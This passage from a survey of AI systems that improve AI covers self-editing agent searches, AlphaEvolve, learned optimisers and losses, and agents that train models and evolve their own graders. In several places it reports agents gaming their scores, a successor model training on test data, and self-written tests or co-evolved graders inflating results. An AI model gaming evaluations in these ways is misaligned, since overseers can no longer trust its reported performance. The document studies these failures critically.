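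The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) scores an agent's whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it pools their results and uses Thompson sampling to choose which clade to extend. This method represents each clade's success rate as a probability distribution, draws one number from each distribution and picks the clade with the highest number. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest number and is tested further.

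Suppose two agents have four children each, and every agent has attempted ten tasks. Agent A solved five, and its children solved three each. Agent B solved four, and its children solved five each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule gives A nearly twice B's weight. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A's clade 17 successes in 50 attempts and B's clade 24, so Thompson sampling with a uniform prior selects B about nine times in ten.

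The Huxley-Gödel paper reports better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine, produced in less computing time. In theory, a program could imitate a Gödel machine if it had exact values for how productive each clade (an agent and its descendants) would become, and if some further assumptions held. In practice, the system has to estimate these values from the descendants produced so far, so its estimate for a new agent is based on little data.

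### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine works on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing agents. That is reasonable for coding tasks, but learning to review papers doesn't teach an agent to program. People wrote o1's prompt for finding improvements, and no agent can change it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes edits into one program that can edit both. It keeps the archive, and its agents wrote reward code for a simulated four-legged robot and predicted whether conferences would accept research papers. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks not used in the search.

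| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the gain, because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5 if half the papers were accepted. The fairest comparison is with the version that people had adapted, and hyperagents' lead over it wasn't statistically significant. Hyperagents did about as well without that human work, which is a useful result. On Polyglot, their score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

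Some of the editors had added code to track scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. One entry in the memory recorded that a version of the paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and that a later correction had made it accept 94% of papers. These additions could help with any task. When the researchers moved evolved editors to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, and held them fixed for 50 rounds, the best graders they produced had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the best graders from the starting editor.

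That advantage shrank over a longer run in which the editors could keep changing. After 200 rounds, searches that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was again not significant. The evolved editors seem to have sped up early progress more than they raised the score a search could eventually reach. The researchers say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, and people still set the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

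How much an editing agent improves another agent can also depend on the task. *RSIFlow* (2026) applied successive versions of an editing agent to the same starting agent. The first version left the starting agent's coding score at 48%, and the last raised it to 69%. Its tool-use score ended between 30% and 32% with every version.

### Keeping edits from overfitting

As with *Self-Harness*, choosing the highest scorer among many variants tested on the same tasks favors lucky ones. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20%, the best would probably score about 34% on 50 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is too large for luck to explain, but the reported gains from many other searches are only a few points. Some variants have also gamed their scores, although in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) agents did this less as they were rewritten.

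The problem gets worse if an AI writes its own tests. The agent-building system in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) creates a benchmark and uses it to improve the agent it is building. Of 132 builds, 86 reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, after an average of two or three evaluations. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that the paper examines more closely, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the system's own tests and 3.2 points on held-out tests.

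Even a perfectly accurate test can lead a search to make an agent worse if it measures slightly the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a benchmark with a time limit. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. Each edit makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, and passes the test because the score rises. After ten edits, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

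Two methods from 2026 are designed to restrain the search. *RRSI* (2026) adapts regularization, which in machine learning means discouraging a model from fitting accidents of its training data. It limits how many mechanisms can change after one round of feedback, since a rise in score after ten simultaneous changes doesn't show which of them helped. It records ideas that earlier tests ruled out, so that the search doesn't try them again. It also doesn't make a change permanent if the gain could come from leaked answers, noise or using more resources.

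*ModularRSI* (2026) divides the scaffold into five modules and improves each separately from the same starting point. The agent looks for faults in its behaviour by comparing records of its attempts, and may then edit only the module being improved. Each edit must run and pass a check that it generalises. A final stage combines the five modules and resolves conflicts. Improving the modules separately makes the effect of each edit easier to see, but edits that help on their own can interfere when combined, so the result depends heavily on the final stage.

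Whether scaffold edits help on new tasks may depend most on what they fix. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks helped only partly on others. By contrast, in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), scaffold edits by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 raised scores on a command-line benchmark by an average of 4.4 points on the tasks used for the search and 4.5 on held-out tasks. One edit followed a failure in which an agent sent a program of about 22.8 kilobytes as a single command, exceeding the limit of about 16 kilobytes. The new code splits long commands into pieces, which would help with any task that needs a long program.

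## Architectures, training methods and training code designed by AI

A better network design or training method can help every model that developers later train with it, while an edit to a scaffold helps the agents that run on it. Automated searches for such designs began before language models could write useful code, and those early searches show that results depend heavily on what people let the search change.

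### Searching for network designs

A neural network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, their sizes and how they connect. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network, the controller, to design other networks. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, and which earlier layers would feed into it. A program built each network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The controller's reward was based on the trained network's accuracy on images set aside for validation.

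The search space is the set of plans the controller can write. With four options for each of the three filter settings, a layer has 64 possible forms, and a 15-layer network has about $10^{27}$. Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors, and its best design was about as accurate as the best human-designed networks.

Later methods needed less computation. NASNet searched for one small block and repeated it to build the whole network. ENAS let all the candidate networks share one set of weights, so none had to be trained from scratch, and it finished a search in less than a day on a single processor. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random, with the same weight sharing, did about as well as ENAS. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the people who designed a search space with few bad networks in it.

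EfficientNet, a widely used family of image networks, is based on a design found by automated search. In 2017, a search over simple formulas found the Swish function, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, which many language models now use in their layers, including Meta's Llama family. People had already proposed the same function under another name. Humans also designed the transformer, the overall architecture of those models.

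### Searching for learning rules

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the usual formula with a small neural network, trained so that the models it updated would reach a low loss. A later learned optimiser, VeLO, took about 4,000 months of processor time to train. It needed no tuning on many small problems but did worse on models much larger than those used in its training, and few developers adopted it.

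Other searches looked for a readable formula. AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. A 2023 search that started from AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, produced Lion. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, Lion updates each weight $w$ from its gradient $g$ and a running average $m$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

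If $m$ is 0.3 and $g$ is −1, the sum is 0.17, so the weight falls by the step size $\eta$, just as it would if the sum were 0.0017. Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. At four bytes per average, this saves 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Google used Lion in a model for search advertising, though AdamW remained more common for language models.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this line of work with showing that algorithm design can be automated, but points out that the searches covered small spaces and relied on short test problems. Language models removed the need to define a space in advance, because they can propose any program they can write.

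### DiscoPOP: loss functions proposed by a language model

In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for alternatives to the loss function in DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of good and bad answers. GPT-4 explained an idea and wrote it as a Python function. The system checked that the function ran, used it to fine-tune a Gemma 7B model and scored that model on a set of conversations. GPT-4 was then given the score and proposed another function. The process produced about 100 proposals.

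The best-known result, DiscoPOP, blends two existing losses. With $m$ now standing for the margin between the good and bad answers, as in SPIN and DPO,

$$L = (1-s)\log(1+e^{-m}) + s\,e^{-m}, \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}(m/0.05)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which dominates when $m$ is clearly negative, and the second is an exponential loss, which dominates when $m$ is positive. At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and the blended loss is 0.85. As $m$ increases, the loss rises to 0.88 at $m = 0.07$ and then falls steadily. The loss also has a local minimum of 0.79 at $m = -0.12$. A pair of answers can stay there, with the bad answer slightly favoured, unless training on other pairs moves its $m$ past 0.07. Perhaps this helps by leaving doubtful or mislabelled pairs alone.

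The DiscoPOP loss initially pushes the model in the wrong direction, so an engineer would probably not have chosen it. In Lu and colleagues' tests on dialogue, summaries and film reviews, it still did about as well as DPO or better.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to any program that can be scored automatically. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

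1. It draws some of the better programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose edits to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database and can seed later rounds.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the program database stays varied. Some versions keep several separate populations, called islands. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, so a long program can survive even if a shorter one scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of agents serves the same purpose.

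The evaluator limits where the method works. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends the method for fields such as mathematics and computer science, where progress can be measured clearly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that users usually supply the evaluator, and that writing a good one can be most of the work. Accounts of AlphaEvolve's discoveries tend to leave out the work experts did to guide it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions.

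The search also works with models other than Google's. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open version of AlphaEvolve that matched or beat the original's published results on five of nine problems.

### What AlphaEvolve has saved

Google first used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. When a data centre machine runs out of memory, its spare processors can't be used. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines so that this happens less often. Google Cloud reports that the formula recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

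Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, also report that it found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, by up to 32.5%, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips.

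All of these improvements make the same calculations more efficient without changing what Gemini learns. They help to train the next Gemini, which may then power AlphaEvolve. This loop is slow if each discovery saves only 1% of training time. Ten such discoveries, each saving 1% of the remaining time, would cut training time by 9.6%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the following year:

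| Where it was used | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Google's AI chips | A circuit design built into the next generation |
| Cache policy (which data to keep in fast memory) | Two days for work that had taken people months |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| A large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled, with better quality |
| Schrödinger's models of forces between atoms | Training and use about four times faster |
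| A network that plans electricity flows | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% |

The use of these changes in products is better evidence than a benchmark score. But all the figures come from Google or its customers, and the reports of the larger gains don't describe the starting point. The starting point matters because doubling the training speed of untuned code is much easier than speeding up Gemini's training by 1%.

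### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic measures something similar with a fixed task. A Claude model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make it run as fast as possible. *When AI Builds Itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) reports that the best model achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

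That is fast progress on a real engineering skill, but it doesn't mean that research went 52 times faster. The number compares the program's running time before and after the changes and doesn't measure how long the work took. It also depends on how slow the program was to begin with, and a program that can be made 52 times faster is very inefficient. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speed-up for Gemini's matrix multiplications, which engineers had already tuned.

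Research also involves more than running code. If a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes on work that becomes $s$ times faster, and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If 30% of a project's time is spent waiting for training code of this kind, a 3x speed-up in the code makes the project 1.25 times as fast, and a 52x speed-up makes it 1.42 times as fast. Even code that ran instantly would make the project only 1.43 times as fast. AI may also speed up the other 70%, but that has to be measured separately, because tasks such as choosing a question or interpreting an ambiguous result have no code running time to compare.

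### AI designs compared with the best human methods

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents broader problems and compared their solutions with published ones. The six tasks were recognising bird species, labelling emotions in text, classifying nodes in a graph, predicting missing links, and forecasting two kinds of time series. Six agents tried each task with and without a folder of relevant papers and code, making 72 combinations. For each combination, the agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions.

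Ten of the 72 matched or beat the best human result. Eight of those were on emotion labelling, where the human record was 55.2% and the best agent scored 56.4%. The other two were on bird species and weather forecasting. On link prediction, the best agent scored 64.9%, compared with 76.6% for the human record. The agents received their score on the final test after each submission, and the comparison used their best attempt, so luck may account for some of the narrow wins.

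Yang and colleagues measured how far a design departs from known ones by dividing the methods for each task into modules and listing the options that 327 human reference entries had used for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For example, if an agent takes a published bird classifier and changes only how it augments the training images, the distance is 1.

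Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had a distance of zero from some human method, and another 28.4% had a distance of one. Of all the choices within modules, 95.3% already appeared in human work. Only 3.2% of methods didn't fit the modules at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task.

Every human method fits the modules automatically because the modules come from those methods. These figures therefore don't show that agents are less original than people. A fairer comparison would build the modules from older papers and measure how far newer human papers depart from them. Most of those newer papers would probably also change one or two parts of an existing method.

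Methods that departed further from known ones were not necessarily better, either. MLEvolve, a search system running on GPT 5.5, departed furthest, with more than half of its methods differing from the nearest human method in at least three modules. It had one of the worst average rankings. On weather forecasting, though, the best solution by any agent differed from the nearest human method in three modules and had a 4.6% lower error than the human record.

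All ten record-level results relied on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. This reliably adds a little accuracy and requires no new idea. The agents also rarely consulted existing research. Only 2 of the 60 runs with internet access searched for existing methods, and agents that received the papers opened 5.4% of them.

### Agents that train language models

In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one processor to raise a pretrained language model's score on a benchmark. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,338 of these runs. It separated strategy (the training algorithm, data source and order of stages) from execution (details such as learning rates, data formats and bug fixes).

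An agent might score 65 with a strategy that could have reached 70, when the best possible strategy could have reached 80. It lost 10 points through its choice of strategy and 5 through execution, so executing the same strategy better could recover only those 5 points.

Agents changed strategy between one training run and the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Whatever the benchmark, Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all the weights, and Codex CLI by training a small set of added weights, as in LoRA. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which seems generous, because the researchers could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs.

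They then tested three explanations with Claude Opus 4.6, which had to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on school mathematics, coding and competition problems. To test the first, that the agent lacked experience, they gave it a journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent to evaluate its models. This raised the average score from 33.3% to 48.6%, still below the 62.8% scored by the official trained version of the same model. The agent accepted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 about strategy. In one run it wrote a reinforcement learning script but never executed it.

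More computation didn't change the strategy either. On the competition problems, about 14 million extra tokens bought one more correct answer.

Finally, the researchers copied a partly finished run and told the agent in the copy to switch to a named alternative strategy. The copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent's problem is that it does not decide to switch. It may equally be unable to tell which alternative is better, because the instruction that worked also made that choice for it. The researchers chose the alternatives and when to switch, and they tested only one run per benchmark.

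Newer models may behave differently. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 because its successors gave more variable results or trained on test data, which would have made their scores meaningless.

### Rewriting the training algorithm

In *AI4AI-Bench*, agents start from working research code and have to improve its training algorithm. RSIBench-Data, described earlier, allowed changes to the training data and little else. The ten projects each use a different kind of method, from reward modelling to pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights. An agent has four hours on one processor and a quick test to guide it. The system then discards everything except the code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours and applies a final evaluation that the agent could not run. It runs and evaluates the original code in the same way.

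A score of 0 means the model knows nothing about the task, 0.1 matches the original code, and 1 is a perfect result. For example, raising a success rate from 42.4% to 62.2% closes 34% of the gap to 100%, which gives a score of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.34 \approx 0.41$. The average score across 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result scored lower than the original code.

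The table shows the best of the 29 attempts at each project.

| Project | Original code | Best attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles, by reinforcement learning | 17.0% solved | 100% | 1.00 |
| Image generation | 5.84 for appearance | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Pruning (lower is better) | 53.4 perplexity | 13.0 | 0.42 |
| Preference training | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Unlearning chosen facts | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
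| Reward modelling | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Averaging 72 image models | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Generating molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| On-policy distillation | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning for code | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |

A perfect score is often impossible, so a low score doesn't mean that a human expert would have done better, and Chi and colleagues included no human attempts for comparison. The usual model for rating an image's appearance learned from human ratings between 1 and 10, so a score of 17.7 probably means that training exploited flaws in the rating model. On the last few projects, the best of 29 attempts barely beat the original, and some of that improvement may be chance.

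A language model classified the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 altered only how training ran, such as its length or settings. The other 122 altered the learning method, such as the loss or update rule, and had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger models changed the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of doing so. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

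The most successful agents abandoned the method they had been given. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the best agents dropped reinforcement learning and instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the optimal move and trained the model to imitate those moves. In one pruning submission, the agent added rounds of distillation to a procedure that had involved no training. This produced a much better small network, but it doesn't show that the agent found a better way to choose which weights to remove.

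### Training a model to do this work

These agents ran on general-purpose models, whereas *Frontis-MA1* describes a model with 35 billion weights trained specifically for machine-learning engineering. It learned to draft a program, improve one, repair one, and combine two. Its developers built 5,758 tasks, mostly from the data-science site Kaggle, and a program written for any of these tasks can be run and scored. They fine-tuned the model on 26,259 successful examples from stronger models and then used reinforcement learning.

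A search keeps only its best program, so the reinforcement learning favours the top of each group. Instead of GRPO's advantage, it uses approximately

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{mean of } e^{\beta r_j} \text{ over the other attempts}} - 1$$

Suppose four programs earn rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. GRPO would give the top two programs advantages of 0.73 and 1.21. With $\beta = 3$, this formula gives them 0.44 and 3.35, so the best program has nearly eight times the weight of the second-best.

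On 22 Kaggle competitions, with 12 hours for each, the original model won a medal in 26 of 66 attempts (39.4%) and the trained model in 40 (60.6%), using the same search program. An enhanced search raised the rate to 71.2%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ten problems from scientific papers, the trained model matched the published result on seven and the original on five, a difference that could be due to chance.

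Some of this improvement comes from distilling the stronger models that wrote the examples. The developers also acknowledge that Frontis-MA1 works on separate machine-learning programs rather than on language models like itself, and that the search procedure around it stays largely fixed.

### Whether any of this is new

Good evidence supports the criticism that agents only recombine known methods. Yang and colleagues measured this directly, and the Sokoban agents succeeded with imitation learning, which long predates them. Chi and colleagues also cite a study of autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's experiment in which an agent is allowed to rewrite a whole training script. The agent's edits closely resembled a search over settings, and they did worse than standard programs for searching settings.

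But people also usually make progress in this field by combining known parts, so a standard that disqualified methods for doing this would exclude nearly all human inventions too. Adam, the basis of AdamW, combined momentum with an existing way of scaling each weight's step. The AI-designed DiscoPOP blends two known losses into one with a shape that neither of them has.

AlphaEvolve has the best claim to results that people didn't already have. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can check the multiplication count, so this result doesn't depend on Google DeepMind's word. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called AlphaEvolve's chip circuit counterintuitive. Neither result is a new way for a model to learn, though DiscoPOP and Lion are closer to that.

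The difference may be partly due to how long a trial takes. A program can check a matrix algorithm or time a piece of code quickly, and AlphaEvolve may test thousands of candidates. In *AI4AI-Bench*, the median run with OpenAI's models at the highest effort made 16 evaluations. With so few trials, an agent will usually miss a good idea that is rare, though more trials wouldn't help an agent that keeps proposing the same thing. Yang and colleagues' agents could submit ten solutions, but typically tried three or four distinct designs.

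## Systems in which AI fills several roles at once

Most of the experiments described so far let an AI change one thing, such as the training data or the agent's code, while people kept the rest fixed. That makes results easier to interpret, but it can waste effort, because some faults are easier to fix with new instructions and others with training. An AI that can change the data, the training and the scaffold can choose the fix that suits each fault, but if it misdiagnoses a fault, it can build the same mistake into all three.

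### One loop from failure to fix

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, describes a loop of this kind for an agent that carries out tasks on a phone. Suppose a user asks the agent to move a dinner to Friday and tell the guests. It changes the calendar, the message to the guests fails to send, and the agent reports that it has finished. One round of improvement would go roughly like this:

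1. A verifier marks the attempt as failed, and a program stores the full record, including the error message.
2. Analysis agents group the record with other cases in which the agent stopped too early. If the existing tasks cover this fault poorly, other agents write new ones, each with a goal, a starting state and a test for completion. Tasks that the agent already does reliably come up less often.
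3. People approve, revise or reject the proposed data. The approved set then stays fixed for the next round of training.
4. The model trains by reinforcement learning, and a language model adjusts the reward settings at intervals.
5. The updated model attempts a separate set of development tasks with its old instructions. A language model reads the results and revises the instructions, perhaps adding a rule to check that messages were sent. The next round of training uses the new instructions.

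AI supplies all three kinds of contribution here. The new tasks provide learning experience, and the revised instructions are a system change. The reward settings are mainly feedback, because changing them would change the rewards given for the same attempts.

The reward in step 4 depends on how often the model succeeds at a task. If $\bar s$ is the share of successful attempts in a group, attempt $i$ earns

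$$R_i = s_i + \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{prog}}\, g_i & \text{if } \bar s < p_{\text{low}} \\ 0 & \text{if } p_{\text{low}} \le \bar s < p_{\text{high}} \\ -\lambda_{\text{eff}}\, e_i & \text{if } \bar s \ge p_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $g_i$ measures partial progress and $e_i$ measures the cost of the attempt. On hard tasks, the model gets some credit for partial progress. On easy ones, it loses a little for wasted steps. The language model chooses the two weights and the two thresholds, within ranges that people set.

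GRPO's usual formula wouldn't work as intended in the last case. Suppose every attempt succeeds, half at a cost of 0.2 and half at 0.4, with $\lambda_{\text{eff}} = 0.1$. The rewards are 0.98 and 0.96, and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1. Saving a few steps would then count as much as succeeding instead of failing does in a group where half the attempts succeed. Alibaba's team therefore doesn't let the divisor fall below $\sqrt{p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})}$. With $p_{\text{high}} = 0.8$, the divisor is 0.4 and the advantages shrink to 0.025 and −0.025. In tests, the whole reward scheme cut output length by 32.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, at about the same accuracy. Without the minimum divisor, outputs became even shorter but accuracy fell. Neither test compared the language model's settings with fixed ones, so it's unknown how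 much of the benefit came from the AI.

On MobilePA-Bench, a set of more than 1,700 phone tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% before this training, 71.9% after it, and 77.1% once the team added the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.8%, about the same as the trained model with the scaffold.

A separate experiment tested whether it helps to alternate between training the model and revising its instructions. On the team's internal benchmark, the model scored 82.7% alone, 84.2% with the scaffold and 88.5% after four rounds of alternation. On MCPMark, a general test of tool use, it scored 38.0% alone, 42.3% with the scaffold and 47.0% after three rounds. On both tests, the model scored more than four points higher after alternation than with the scaffold alone, but neither baseline seems to have had the extra rounds of training. Comparison with a model trained for the same number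 of rounds with unchanged instructions would show how much the revisions contributed. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* presents the loop as a route towards sustained autonomous co-evolution and doesn't claim to have achieved it.

### One model as agent, evaluator and optimiser

Alibaba's loop has verifiers for many tasks and human reviewers for the data. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASS, a method that uses neither. It is meant for open-ended research tasks that even experts may struggle to judge. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, evaluates it and decides how to reorganise it.

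The method alternates between changing a workflow and changing the model's weights. A workflow is a text that divides a task among copies of the model. It gives each copy a role and instructions, specifies what it must report back, and sets the order of work. The model carries out a task with one workflow, compares the result with the best so far, and writes a new workflow based on its own comments. It then runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results against one another. The 15 best records become training examples, with the workflow removed from the prompt so that the model learns to organise the work without one. In the next cycle, the trained model carries out the tasks, compares the results and writes the workflows.

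Lee and colleagues used twelve research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, all written by GPT-5.5. They trained on eight and kept three for testing; the search found no improved workflow for the remaining one. To measure progress, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the results, but did not feed their verdicts back into the improvement loop. The model won 53.9% of comparisons with its original version after one cycle and 69.9% after two. These comparisons are better evidence than the model's evaluation of itself, though they cover only three tasks and the outside judges are also language models.

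Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The average score on MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40. The ScienceAgentBench score rose from 28.8% to 31.7%, not much more than the variation between runs. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 score fell slightly, from 37.3% to 35.2%.

MASS trained the model only on records of doing tasks, but the model also got better at judging and at writing workflows. Its verdicts matched those of the outside judges 73% of the time at first and 93% after two cycles. To test the workflows separately, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own workflows and those written by the model after one cycle. The later workflows won 64% of comparisons. Because the same model carried out both sets, this is evidence of an improver gain.

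They also replaced some of the roles with GPT-5.5 to find out which one slowed the search. Replacing only the evaluator helped less than replacing both the evaluator and the optimiser, which suggests that the original model's proposals slowed the search more than its judgments did. Even without GPT-5.5, the original model eventually found workflows that the outside judges unanimously preferred for 11 of the 12 tasks. But it often followed a good workflow with a much worse one, so the search depended on the model choosing the right one to keep.

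### Why shared errors don't cancel

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model's feedback on its own work can reinforce its errors, because the same learned assumptions shape the work, the evaluation and the revision. Suppose a model tends to leave out trading costs. As the agent, it tests an investment strategy without them. As the evaluator, it picks the strategy with the highest apparent profit. As the optimiser, it uses that evaluation to instruct the next team to trade more often, which would raise the omitted costs. Training on the winning records then strengthens the tendency to leave them out.

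If every copy of a model leaves out trading costs, averaging repeated checks doesn't remove the error, just as it doesn't remove a judge's consistent biases. Giving the copies different job titles doesn't help either. Models from different families can also share errors. Zhou found that training against one judge made other judges accept more wrong answers.

Using one model for several roles is safer when some information comes from outside the model. In Absolute Zero, one model invents the problems and solves them, but Python supplies the answers. MASS also gets some outside information, because its agents write and run code. This may partly explain why it improved despite using a single model, but running code doesn't catch every mistake. For example, a program that leaves out trading costs still runs without an error message.

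### Agents and graders that evolve together

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets graders evolve too, but uses outside data to decide which grader to trust. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and its agents and graders share a codebase that the system can edit.

The search runs in stages, and one fixed grader scores all the agents within each stage. During the stage, the system also develops candidate graders and tests them on data with known answers, such as human marks for olympiad proofs. At the end of the stage, a candidate replaces the current grader only if it does better on that data. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old grader, since mixing two graders' marks would make agents hard to compare.

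One grader counts as better than another if it has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy. With $S$ right verdicts and $F$ wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution. A grader that gets 18 of 20 cases right has an estimate of about 0.73, and one that gets 85 of 100 right has about 0.78. The second counts as better despite its lower success rate because it has been tested on more cases.

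The proof-writing results show why it matters who grades the final test. Three graders scored each proof from 0 to 7, and one of them came from the system itself. Iacob and colleagues report the average with and without that grader, so we can calculate that grader's scores from the difference.

| Proof writer | All three graders | Without the system's own grader | Own grader alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
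| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 4.03 | 4.93 |
| Pipeline designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Search with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.99 |

The system's lead over the human-designed pipeline comes entirely from its own grader's scores. That grader may have detected real merits that the others missed, since it was the most accurate on proofs that people had marked. But the proof writer had evolved under graders from the same search, so it could have learned to write proofs that those graders score highly. With standard errors of about 0.4, even the original lead could be due to chance.

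The results for writing scientific papers hold up better. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-grader search and 40.5% of those from the best Red Queen writer. Without the Red Queen system's own reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%. Without the reviewer evolved by the fixed-grader search as well, they are 6.5% and 22.5%. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on either system's own reviewer. However, the reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 1% to 64%, and no human reviewed any of the papers.

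Iacob and colleagues also found that the reviewer from the fixed-grader search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate on papers with known decisions. This corrects a bias only if the AI papers didn't deserve a higher acceptance rate. The reward for rejecting them doesn't depend on whether each paper was good.

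An evolved grader can also help when a reliable test exists. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search added an evolved code reviewer to the usual tests. The resulting agent, running GPT-6 Astra at low effort, passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from the fixed-grader search and 68.8% for Astra with a basic scaffold. The benchmark's own tests decided the final score, so the agent couldn't raise it just by meeting the reviewer's criteria. The percentages are consistent with 112 attempts per agent. If that is the number, the lead over the fixed-grader search is eight attempts and may be partly luck.

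### AI in whole research projects

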